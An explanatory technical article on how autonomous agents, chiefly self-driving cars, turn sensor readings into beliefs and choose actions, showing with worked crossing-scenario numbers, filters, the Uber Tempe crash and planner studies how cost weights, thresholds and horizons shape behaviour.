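# The sense-decide-act loop in autonomous agents and where the objective enters the decision

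## The loop and one pass through it with numbers

An autonomous agent is a system that takes in readings from its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that browse the web on someone's behalf are all agents. They repeat a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In many of them, deciding is an optimisation problem. The agent uses the readings to build a description of its situation, predicts what each available action would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes and takes the action with the best score.

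People supply the scores, because no sensor measures how bad a collision is compared with arriving ten seconds late. They make that comparison either explicitly, as a number, or as a side effect of another engineering decision. It matters where the comparison enters the agent's decision, because an agent can read its surroundings correctly, compute without error and still do something nobody wanted.

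### Terms

In this example, the agent is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as a signal from a pedestrian detector. It may not match what is true, since a detector can fire at a shadow. The state is the set of variables the agent's model uses to describe the situation, such as whether a person is about to step out. The colour of the person's coat is not part of the state unless the model has a variable for it.

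An observation rarely determines the state, so the agent keeps a belief, which is the probability it gives each possible state after its observations. It also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The objective is the function that scores outcomes. The decision step maximises it, or minimises it if the engineers have written it as a cost. Many designs supply the objective as a reward for each step, and a cost is then a reward with the sign reversed. A constraint is a condition that every permitted action must meet, whatever its score.

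A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation history or belief. Some agents choose their actions at run time with a planner, which compares candidate actions or action sequences. The planner's horizon is how far ahead it predicts and scores. Other agents have no explicit planner and run a policy fixed by training.

"Goal" and "preference" are looser words. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes allows an agent's goals to be states it tries to reach, a reward it tries to maximise, or internal needs it has to keep within certain limits. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* gives the example of a thermostat, which has a built-in preference for a pleasant room temperature, though it arguably does not know this and the preference is really the designer's. The preference built into an agent can differ from the intended objective, which is what the designers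 or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Misspecification is a difference between the problem the agent solves and the problem people meant it to solve.

### From sense-plan-act to mixed designs

Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control into three parts. A sensing system turned sonar or camera data into a model of the world, a planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recounts how this sense-plan-act design failed. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime. If one step had an unexpected result, the robot would carry out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances, and a researcher would run behind it to press the emergency stop. In 1986 the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture, which stacks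 simple behaviours that connect sensors almost directly to motors. Its rationale was that a reactive robot can sense the world again whenever it needs to, so it doesn't need a central model that can go out of date. Subsumption robots moved around a laboratory quickly and without collisions while sense-plan-act robots were still computing. Progress then stalled, and there is no record of Herbert, a robot for collecting soda cans, completing its whole task without a fault. Sensors also proved a poor substitute for memory, because a sonar pulse can glance off a smooth surface and never return, and a robot that does not remember the wall from a moment ago may drive into it.

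At least three groups then settled, more or less independently, on a three-layer compromise. In Gat's version, a fast controller ties sensors to motors and keeps almost no memory, a sequencer keeps a record of what has happened and selects behaviours, and a slow deliberator makes predictions and plans. Current systems still divide the work roughly by speed, but they use learned models for the parts. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans a robot's steps and hands the movements to a separate vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into motor commands. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* has the same split. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system in which a fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data while a slower vision-language model interprets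 rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The learned parts exchange numerical codes, but the system also produces explicit representations of objects and a road map, partly so that a separate layer can check the result. A modern self-driving car therefore still contains something like a state and a transition model, though they are less neatly separated than in the diagrams of the 1980s.

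### The formal decision process

The standard mathematical statement of the agent's problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried it over from operations research into AI. It has six parts:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the transition model: the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s
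- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the observation model: the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. "Partially observable" means the agent receives the observation o and never the state s itself.

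Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator and a policy. At every step, the estimator computes a new belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, and the policy turns that belief into an action. If the belief is computed correctly, no further detail about the past would help the agent earn more reward. They found that keeping only the most probable state is not enough in general. Their example is a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If it assumes it is on the likelier floor, it has no reason to go and read a sign on the wall, even though that may well be its best action.

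What the agent maximises is an expected sum of rewards. With a finite horizon of k steps it is

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. Designers rarely know the right k, so a common alternative is to sum over an unlimited future and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The sum equals the reward the agent would expect if the run ended with probability 1 − γ at each step, so γ can be read as the chance that the run continues.

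Zheng (2023), in *Generalized Object Search*, a thesis on robots that look for things, builds the same framework starting from the robot's side. A robot has only the sequence of its own actions and observations. A designer could in principle attach a reward to every possible sequence, but there are far too many of them, and how well the task is going may depend on things outside the robot's experience. So the designer defines a state that includes whatever the goal refers to, and attaches the reward to that. For a cleaning robot, the state might include whether a dirty spot remains anywhere in the room, even one it has not observed. On this account, some state variables are included because the objective refers to them, so choosing them is part of choosing the objective. Zheng notes that it is still a research question whether numerical rewards can express every goal people might want a robot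 to have.

### One cycle at a crossing

A car travelling at 10 m/s nears a pedestrian crossing. Based on past experience, the probability that a person steps out is 0.02. The car's detector fires with probability 0.9 if a person steps out and 0.05 if no one does. On this approach, the detector fires.

The belief follows from counting. In 10,000 approaches like this one, a person steps out in 200, and the detector fires in 180 of those. In the other 9,800 it fires by mistake in 490. So it fires 670 times altogether, and 180 of the 670 involve a person:

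belief = 0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27.

The car has three candidate actions. If a person is there, continuing leads to a collision with probability 0.5, slowing with probability 0.02 and stopping with probability 0.001. If nobody is there, no collision can happen. The actions also cost time: 0 for continuing, 4 for slowing and 10 for stopping. The expected cost of each action is

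belief × collision probability × collision cost + delay cost.

Only the collision cost is missing. The table gives the expected costs for three choices of it, with the belief unrounded.

| Action | Collision cost 100,000 | Collision cost 100 | Collision cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 13,433 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| Slow | 541 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Stop | 37 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The car stops when the collision penalty is 100,000, slows when it is 100, and drives on when it is 10. The detector's signal, the belief and the predictions are the same in every column.

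The general rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the belief:

a* = arg min over a of Σₛ b(s) C(s, a),

where b(s) is the probability that the belief gives to state s, and C(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in that state. The textbook chapter *Simple Decisions* states the rule with utilities in place of costs, as the principle of maximum expected utility, and traces it to four conditions on rational preferences. One is that they are complete (for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent), and another is that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The conditions fix a utility function only up to scale and shift, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Doubling every cost in the example, or adding 50 to the total for every action, changes no decision.

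The collision penalty of 100,000 has meaning only relative to the penalties for delay. An engineer who enters 100,000 is treating a guaranteed stop, with its penalty of 10, as exactly as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision. If the collision penalty were 100, the stop would be as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of a collision, and if it were 10, as bad as a certain collision. Presumably no engineer believes a stop and a collision are equally bad, but one could easily enter a value that implies it.

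With the belief held fixed, the car drives on when the collision cost is below about 31, slows between about 31 and 1,175, and stops above that. Anyone with access to the planner can easily vary a number this way to find out how much it matters. A tenfold error in the 100,000 would not change the decision here, but a tenfold error in the 100 could turn slowing into driving on, as the last column of the table shows.

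The objective also determines how much the sensor is worth. If the detector does not fire, the belief falls to about 0.002, and a car with a collision cost of 100,000 slows but does not stop. Without a detector, that car would have only the prior of 0.02 and would stop at every crossing, at an expected cost of 12. The detector lowers the expected cost to 10.2. *Simple Decisions* calls this kind of improvement the value of information. With a collision cost of 10, the value is zero because the car drives on whether or not the detector fires, and better perception would not help it. The car's detector and arithmetic could both be working correctly, so an engineer who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

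The example reduces a POMDP to one decision. In a full POMDP, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, actions generally both change the world and gather information. Slowing, for example, gives the detector time for another reading, a benefit the table leaves out. The car also operates in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes the observations that follow. A person at the kerb may notice the car braking and step out because of it, so the figure of 0.02 depends partly on what the car does.

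### Where a choice of objective enters

The objective enters the decision most obviously through the collision cost. It also enters through other choices, several of which do not look like choices about values when an engineer makes them.

- An objective can score only what the state variables describe. The crossing model has a single variable, whether a person is there, so a rear-end crash after hard braking costs this car nothing. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) contains a real case of a variable dropping out. Its comparison method is a POMDP for crosswalks in which the pedestrian's posture can be distracted, walking or stopped. For their own implementation the experimenters set posture to stopped, and from then on no decision could depend on whether the pedestrian was distracted.

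- Detection thresholds contain a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose the perception software reports a person only when the probability exceeds 0.5. At 0.27 it reports nothing, the planner works with a probability of zero, and the car drives on even with a collision cost of 100,000. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a missed person and a false alarm are equally bad. By the costs in the example they are nowhere near equal: with a collision cost of 100,000, stopping beats slowing as soon as the belief passes about 0.003. The engineer who tunes the threshold may never have been in the same meeting as the one who sets the collision cost.

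- The cost terms and their weights are where people usually look first, and published models differ in both. The crosswalk POMDP just mentioned adds up terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) gives 100 points for completing the path and takes away 5 when the car exceeds 6 m/s without a crossing pedestrian in view, with a collision cost that is orders of magnitude larger. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) a simulated pedestrian loses 120 points for a collision, 3 for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle and 0.02 for each tenth of a second. A collision is therefore worth 600 seconds of delay, leaving aside the 40 points for success that the pedestrian also forgoes. Those numbers are for imitating people on foot and not for driving a car, but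 they give a sense of scale. If the delay costs at the crossing are in seconds, the same exchange rate makes the collision cost 600, and the car slows without stopping.

- A constraint can settle the decision before any weighing starts. Under the belief of 0.27 the overall collision probabilities are about 0.13 for continuing, 0.005 for slowing and 0.0003 for stopping. If the rule is that no action may exceed 0.001, the car has to stop, even with a collision cost of 10. If the limit is 0.01, slowing becomes permissible, and with a collision cost of 10 or 100 the car slows. If the limit is 0.0001, no action qualifies and the designer needs a fallback. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Someone has to decide which limits and laws the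 layer enforces, and how strictly.

- The horizon sets which consequences count. If the crossing were 30 metres ahead, the car would reach it in three seconds at its present speed, and a planner with a two-second horizon would find no collision to avoid. A discount factor acts more gradually. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) the reward for a car at a crosswalk has no explicit term for time, and a discount factor of 0.99 supplies the hurry. Each step of waiting takes 1% off the final reward, so a wait of about 69 steps halves it. It would be easy to take 0.99 for a technical setting, but in that design it is the whole price of delay.

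- Nothing outside the list of candidate actions can win. If stopping were not on the list at the crossing, a car with a collision cost of 100,000 would slow, at an expected cost of 541, and run twenty times the collision risk. Adding an action also changes behaviour, sometimes in the less cautious direction. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a POMDP planner with automatic emergency braking, partly so that the car could drive faster past blocked views in non-critical situations. Depending on the settings, the behaviour in its experiments ranged from a conservative style that never triggered the emergency brake to a faster one that always needed it to avoid a collision. The experimenters reported that finding appropriate reward parameters was challenging.

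- The reward used in training shapes a policy that may never compute a cost on the road. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) a simulated vehicle earns 40 points for getting across, minus 0.5 for each unit of time, and loses 40 for a collision and 30 for failing to yield. Failing to yield is thus three quarters as bad as hitting someone. The penalty applies only if the pedestrian is within 3 metres of the kerb, among other conditions, at the moment the vehicle enters a zone 5 metres from the crossing, so a person who is hurrying towards the kerb from 4 metres away does not count. Waymo also trains its driving model with rewards and penalties in simulation, and uses a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate the driving. According to Waymo, the Critic's tuning covers compliance with traffic law and also how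 comfortable the braking feels, which is a matter on which passengers and the drivers behind them may disagree.

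## From sensor readings to an estimate of the situation

The car at the crossing got its belief of 0.27 from a single detector reading. A real car receives many readings a second, and the pedestrian moves between them. The usual way to keep a belief current is the Bayes filter, which alternates two steps. Prediction carries the old belief forward with the transition model, and correction adjusts the result to the new observation. In the POMDP notation, with b̄ for the predicted belief:

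Prediction: b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Correction: b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Σₓ O(x, a, o) b̄(x)

The denominator sums over all states x and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, derives both steps from the Markov assumption.

Suppose the car takes a second reading half a second after the first. If a person was about to step out, the probability that they still are is 0.9, and if nobody was there, the probability that someone has since arrived is 0.01. Prediction therefore gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.01 × 0.73 ≈ 0.25 that someone is about to step out. Correction raises this to 0.86 if the detector fires again and lowers it to 0.03 if it doesn't. A car with a collision penalty of 100,000 stops in both cases, because stopping is its best action at any probability above about 0.003. With a penalty of 100, the car slows if the detector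 fires again and drives on if it doesn't.

In practice, an agent's components can run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that runs its object detector about 30 times a second, runs its trajectory planner 10 times and updates its 3D map only twice. The planner works from information of different ages. For a car at 10 m/s, a distance measured half a second ago is five metres out of date unless the prediction step updates it to the present.

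When the state is a continuous quantity such as a distance, the sums become integrals that are usually too hard to compute. The Kalman filter avoids them by assuming linear models and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which reduces the belief to a mean and a variance. Suppose the car estimates that the crossing is 30 metres away, with a variance of 2 m². Half a second later, the predicted distance is 25 metres, and uncertainty about the car's motion has raised the variance to 3 m². A range sensor with a noise variance of 1 m² then reads 26 metres.

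- Gain: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75
- New estimate: 25 + 0.75 × (26 − 25) = 25.75 metres
- New variance: (1 − 0.75) × 3 = 0.75 m²

The gain sets how far the estimate moves towards the reading. According to *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), the filter minimises the mean squared error if the noise is Gaussian, and is still the best linear estimator if it isn't. Squared error is itself an objective, and it penalises overestimating the distance by a metre as much as underestimating it by a metre. For a car braking towards a crossing, overestimating is worse, because the car may stop with its bumper where people walk, whereas underestimating only wastes a moment. To leave a margin for this, the planner needs the variance as well as the estimate of 25.75 metres.

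### What the state contains

Li sets two conditions for a state. The current state and the control inputs must determine future states, and the state must contain every property people care about while the system operates. A simple vehicle model needs the car's position, heading and steering angle. Without the heading, the model cannot predict the car's next position. Li calls the second condition subjective. Zheng's cleaning robot meets it by keeping track of dirty spots it has not seen.

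The crossing model does badly on the requirement about evolution because it leaves out the person's position and walking speed, which both affect whether they are about to step out. Its transition probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 are averages over all positions and speeds. The resulting belief would be right on average but wrong for recognisable groups, for example too low for people walking briskly towards the kerb. An engineer can test for this error by grouping logged approaches by a candidate variable, such as walking speed, and checking whether people in each group stepped out as often as the belief implied.

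Which sensors an agent needs depends on its task. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) gives the example of an agent that is placed at random in a 3 × 3 grid and must reach the bottom-right corner. If the agent can always tell which cell it is in, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It does just as well with only two sensors, placed in the right-hand column above the goal, because it can go right until a sensor registers it and then go down. With the same two sensors in badly chosen cells, the best average is 2.75. The well-placed sensors give the agent little information about its position, but enough for this task. If the goal were in the bottom-left corner, the sensors would belong in the left-hand column. Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem of choosing observations within a budget to reach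 a given level of reward, although restricted versions are solvable.

### Object classes and the Tempe crash

Perception software usually assigns each object it detects to one of a fixed list of classes, and uses the class to help predict how the object will move. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 44 mph as it approached a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. In its report HAR-19/03, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her.

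| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
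| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, had the goal of continuing along the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software dropped its tracking history. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a pedestrian's observed velocity, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as one.

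In Bayes filter terms, each reclassification discarded the previous belief. The sensors had located her from about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor failure. A filter could have treated her class as another uncertain variable and kept its estimates of her position and sideways speed when the class changed. Doubt about the class would then have widened the range of predicted paths without resetting it. Engineers can find this kind of error in recorded drives, before anyone is hurt, by comparing each object's predicted position with its measured position a second later and looking separately at objects whose class has just changed.

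Uber's prediction model did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although the company had information that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting people who crossed this way, and their training covered the situation.

The poor estimate was one of several failures. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the braking the system was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make one less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the human operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found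 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when reclassifying it and to allow it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. The new software also no longer suppressed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

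### Modelling the sensor's errors

The belief of 0.86 after two detections is calculated on the assumption that the detector's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a shadow set the detector off the first time, the same shadow will probably do so again half a second later. If the second reading always repeats the first, it contains no new information and the belief should stay at 0.25. When the pedestrian's situation does not change between readings, a filter that treats detections as independent raises the belief from 0.02 to 0.99 after three in a row. A car with this fault brakes hard for shadows, and the engineers may respond by making it slower to react to everything. A direct test is to count how often the detector fires again right after a known false alarm, which should be 5% of the time if the errors are independent.

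Errors in the assumed amount of noise are easier to catch. Suppose an engineer enters 0.1 for the range sensor's variance when the true value is 1. The gain rises to 0.97, so the estimate almost copies the reading. The filter then calculates a standard deviation of 0.31 metres for the estimate's error, while the real one is 0.97. The engineer can detect the mistake from the innovation, which is the difference between each reading and its prediction. On the next step, the filter calculates that the innovations should have a variance of 1.2, but their actual variance is 2.9. This check doesn't require the true distance, since the filter computes both the predictions and their expected spread.

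Most detectors today are neural networks, and training them already involves a judgement about which errors matter. Average accuracy counts every mistake equally. The crossing detector is right 94.9% of the time, while a detector that never fires is right 98% of the time, because nobody steps out on 98% of approaches. Choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore select the detector that misses every pedestrian.

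Training an image classifier usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average, over the training images, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) train a traffic-light classifier this way for a simulated car. A red light misread as green adds as much to the training loss as a green light misread as red with the same confidence. But the car's reward is −100 for crossing on red and only −1 for waiting a step.

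Cross-entropy is a reasonable choice in principle because its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Given those probabilities, the planner could apply the −100 and the −1 itself, and the perception engineers would not need to know either number. But a real network has limited data and capacity, and training reduces errors where that lowers the average loss most, so it can prioritise common, harmless confusions over rare, lethal ones. Reporting the errors separately for each class, and weighting them by the planner's penalties, shows whether this has happened.

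### A full belief or one best guess

Many systems pass on only whether the belief exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the crossing car drives on after a detection, although the true expected cost is 13,433 for driving on and 37 for stopping.

One reading from this detector can never raise the belief above 0.27, so a car that decides on one reading would drive on at every approach, at an average cost of 1,000. Without a detector, the same car would stop every time, at a cost of 12. Adding a useful sensor and then thresholding its output therefore raises the average cost about 80-fold. Lowering the threshold helps, but a planner that receives only "person" or "nobody" still cannot choose among three actions. After a silent reading the best choice is to slow, and neither report leads the planner to do that.

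The belief can also be wrong before it reaches the planner. Suppose the car's map marks this as a place where almost nobody crosses, and the filter starts from a prior of 0.0001 in place of 0.02. After a detection,

belief = 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0018.

The car slows when it should stop. The planner calculates an expected cost of 7.6 for slowing, but the true value is 541. The table compares the two errors with the correct calculation, using a collision cost of 100,000.

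| Belief the planner receives after a detection | Action | True expected cost | True average over all approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (correct) | Stop | 37 | 10 |
| 0 (threshold of 0.5) | Continue | 13,433 | 1,000 |
| 0.0018 (wrong map) | Slow | 541 | 136 |

The two faults show up in different ways. If the map were right, the detector would fire on about 501 of every 10,000 approaches. It actually fires on 670, so a few thousand logged approaches would show that the prior is wrong. A second detection also raises the belief enough for the car to stop, unless someone has set the prior to exactly zero and ruled out new arrivals, in which case no observation can raise it. Thresholding does not affect the detector's statistics, so to find it an engineer has to rerun the planner on the unrounded probabilities and see whether the action changes.

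There is a well-known case in which one best guess loses nothing. Control engineers call a policy certainty equivalent if it treats the estimate as the true state and does what would be best in that state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics (2026)* warns that the smallest estimation error does not by itself guarantee the smallest control cost, and then proves that it does under three conditions: linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. The reason is easiest to see with a single quantity x and a cost of (x − a)², where a is the action. If x̂ is the mean of the belief,

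E[(x − a)²] = (x̂ − a)² + variance of x.

The best action is a = x̂ however large the variance. In the full linear problem the controller also cannot affect the variance, so it gains nothing by accounting for uncertainty. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) extends the result beyond Gaussian noise to a much wider range of noise, provided the controller uses the true conditional mean instead of the Kalman estimate.

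The crossing meets none of the three conditions. A person is either there or not, so the mean of the belief, 0.27 of a person, is not a possible state and has no best action. Rounding the mean to "nobody" ignores the small probability that accounts for nearly all the expected loss. The car's action also affects what it learns, since slowing gives it time to take another reading.

Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, derive a general bound on the loss from such a policy. For a single decision, the loss is at most twice the worst expected estimation error multiplied by how steeply the cost changes with the state. At the crossing, the guess "nobody" has an expected error of 0.27, and the cost of driving on differs by 50,000 between the two states, so the bound is about 26,900. The actual loss is 13,396.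 Acting on a best guess loses little when the estimate is good or the cost varies little with the state, but a possible collision makes the cost vary greatly.

Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that a certainty-equivalent agent never gives up anything to learn the true state, because it already treats its estimate as the truth. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) gives an example in which one control input carries a penalty and has no effect on the state, but changes how much the sensors reveal. A certainty-equivalent controller sets that input to zero and can no longer observe part of the state. Other linear policies achieve a lower total penalty by keeping that part observable.

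*Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) confirms that engineers can still separate the estimator from the policy if the estimator passes on the whole belief. That belief is hard to compute from something as complicated as a camera image.

### Beliefs from camera images

The correction step needs the probability of the observation in each state. For a camera that would mean the probability of every possible picture given a red light, which nobody can write down. Schäfers and colleagues turn the problem round with Bayes' rule. An image classifier f gives the probability of each state given the picture, and they use it directly:

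b′(s′) = f(s′ | image) b̄(s′) / Σₓ f(x | image) b̄(x)

They prove that this equals the ordinary Bayes update if the classifier is exact and the states are equally likely beforehand. The second condition matters in practice. Suppose an engineer trains the pedestrian detector on pictures in which people step out as rarely as they do on the road. Its output after a detection is 0.27, which already includes the prior of 0.02. Feeding that into the formula counts the prior twice and gives a belief of 0.007. With a collision cost of 100, the car would drive on when it should slow. If half the training pictures show someone stepping out, the output is 0.95 and the formula returns the correct 0.27.

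Schäfers and colleagues tested the method with an existing POMDP solver on several small simulated tasks. In one, a car approaches a traffic light and listens for an ambulance. In another, an agent finds its way around a 5 × 5 grid by recognising a different species of flower in each cell. The scores are average discounted rewards, so higher is better.

| Method | Intersection | Flower grid |
|---|---|---|
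| Solver receives the true visual state | −3.32 | 57.8 |
| Perception-based beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 |
| Latest image only, no history | −3.41 | 45.1 |
| Reinforcement learning directly from images | −6.35 | 34.5 |
| Images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 |

History made little difference at the intersection, where the classifier was good and the light changed at random. It improved results by more than 11 points on the flower grid, where the classifier made more mistakes and the agent could use its knowledge of where it had just been to correct them.

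The experimenters then corrupted some of the images with black and white specks until the classifier was right on only about 40% of them. The perception-based methods generally degraded more slowly than the others. Two variants tried to account for the classifier's uncertainty, one by discarding uncertain predictions and the other by giving them less weight. Discarding helped at the intersection when many images were noisy, but it hurt on the flower grid, probably because narrowing 25 flowers down to three still provides useful information. On clean images at the intersection, both variants scored somewhat worse than the plain method. Corruption did the most damage to all three methods at the intersection, because the classifier was often confident but wrong about noisy images, and a measure of its uncertainty cannot detect those errors.

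## Predicting the results of each action and searching for the best

At the crossing, the car compared three actions using collision probabilities given in advance. A real planner has to work out such figures itself, by predicting where the car and everyone near it will be after each action. The usual method is model predictive control. Starting from the current belief, the planner runs a candidate sequence of actions forward through the transition model and adds up the cost of the predicted steps. It does the same for other sequences and picks the cheapest. The car carries out only the first action of that sequence, then takes a new observation, updates its belief and plans again. At each round the planner solves

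min over a₀, …, a_{H−1} of E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + V(s_H)]

Here s₀ follows the belief b, each later state follows the transition model T, and all actions and states must meet the constraints. H is the horizon in steps, c is the cost of one step, and V is an estimate of the costs after the horizon.

Replanning corrects many errors because each new plan starts from where the car is. But the formula compares fixed sequences of actions, so it leaves out the value of information the car will gain on the way, such as the extra detector reading it gets by slowing down. A planner that compared policies would include that value but would need much more computation.

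### Horizon, final cost and candidates

If the horizon is too short, an agent may predict a danger too late to avoid it. With a horizon of half a second and V set to zero, a car at 10 m/s doesn't predict crossing a stop line until the line is 5 metres away. Stopping takes 7.1 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s², so even with full braking from there, the car crosses the line at 5.5 m/s. Engineers can lengthen the horizon, or they can write a V with a large penalty for ending the horizon too fast to stop in the distance left. The penalty takes less computation than a longer horizon, but it also depends on the 7 m/s² figure, so an error in the braking model affects V as well as the predictions.

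A badly chosen V can send an agent the wrong way. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that steers a simulated agent through two rooms joined by a door. It uses a learned world model, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. The planner looked 25 steps ahead, and its final cost was the squared distance between the predicted list and the list for an image of the goal. This cost rises with the agent's real distance from the goal only up to about 80 units. It then stays flat until about 120 units and falls beyond that, so moving away from the goal can lower the cost. The agent reached 26% of goals that were 100 steps away, and in most failures it ended farther from the goal than it started. When Singh replaced the final cost with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images, the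 agent reached 98% with the same world model. With another set of weights for the same kind of model, the best replacement raised the success rate from 14% to 70%. The evidence comes from one simple environment and one training run per model.

Long horizons have a different problem. Each predicted state feeds the next prediction, so errors build up. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, found this when they trained a simulated driving policy partly on trajectories predicted by a world model. The average return was 371 with 5-step trajectories and 286 with 20-step trajectories. The policy's own value estimates were highest at 20 steps, so using them to choose the horizon would have led to the wrong setting. This horizon was used in training, but errors can build up in the same way when a planner chains predictions at run time.

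The planner also needs candidate action sequences to compare. With three actions and ten decisions a second, a four-second horizon allows 3⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁹, so most planners evaluate only a sample. The popular cross-entropy method draws perhaps 300 random sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats.

How the planner draws them can strongly affect how often it fails. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied world models that read actions in blocks of five. The standard planner drew the five actions in a block independently, so they largely cancelled out and the planner rarely tried a sustained push in one direction. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated it five times. With the same models, cost functions and number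 of predictions, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures (38% at the lower end of the statistical uncertainty) were therefore avoidable without changing the model. The same problem can arise when planning for a car. Stopping from 10 m/s takes about 1.4 seconds of continuous full braking, and a planner that flipped a coin between full brakes and no brakes every tenth of a second would sample that sequence about once in 16,000 tries.

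### Other road users

The transition model has to predict the behaviour of people as well as machines. The simplest approach is to assume that everyone keeps their present velocity. The model then predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there indefinitely, and that one walking towards the road will never stop to let the car pass.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that accounts for how road users respond to one another. The planner considers 128 four-second trajectories for its own car and five predicted trajectories for each nearby vehicle. It repeatedly shifts probability towards the trajectories that score well given what the others will probably do. The researchers tested it against a planner that assumes constant velocity.

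| Test | Constant velocity | Mutual response |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, learned human-like traffic | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Random everyday scenes, learned human-like traffic | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Lane changes, traffic driven by a simple rule | 84.1 | 81.2 |

The planner that assumes constant velocity changes lanes better when the simulator moves the other cars by a simple rule, but worse when their movement is learned. An engineer who tested only against the simple rule would therefore have kept the constant-velocity assumption.

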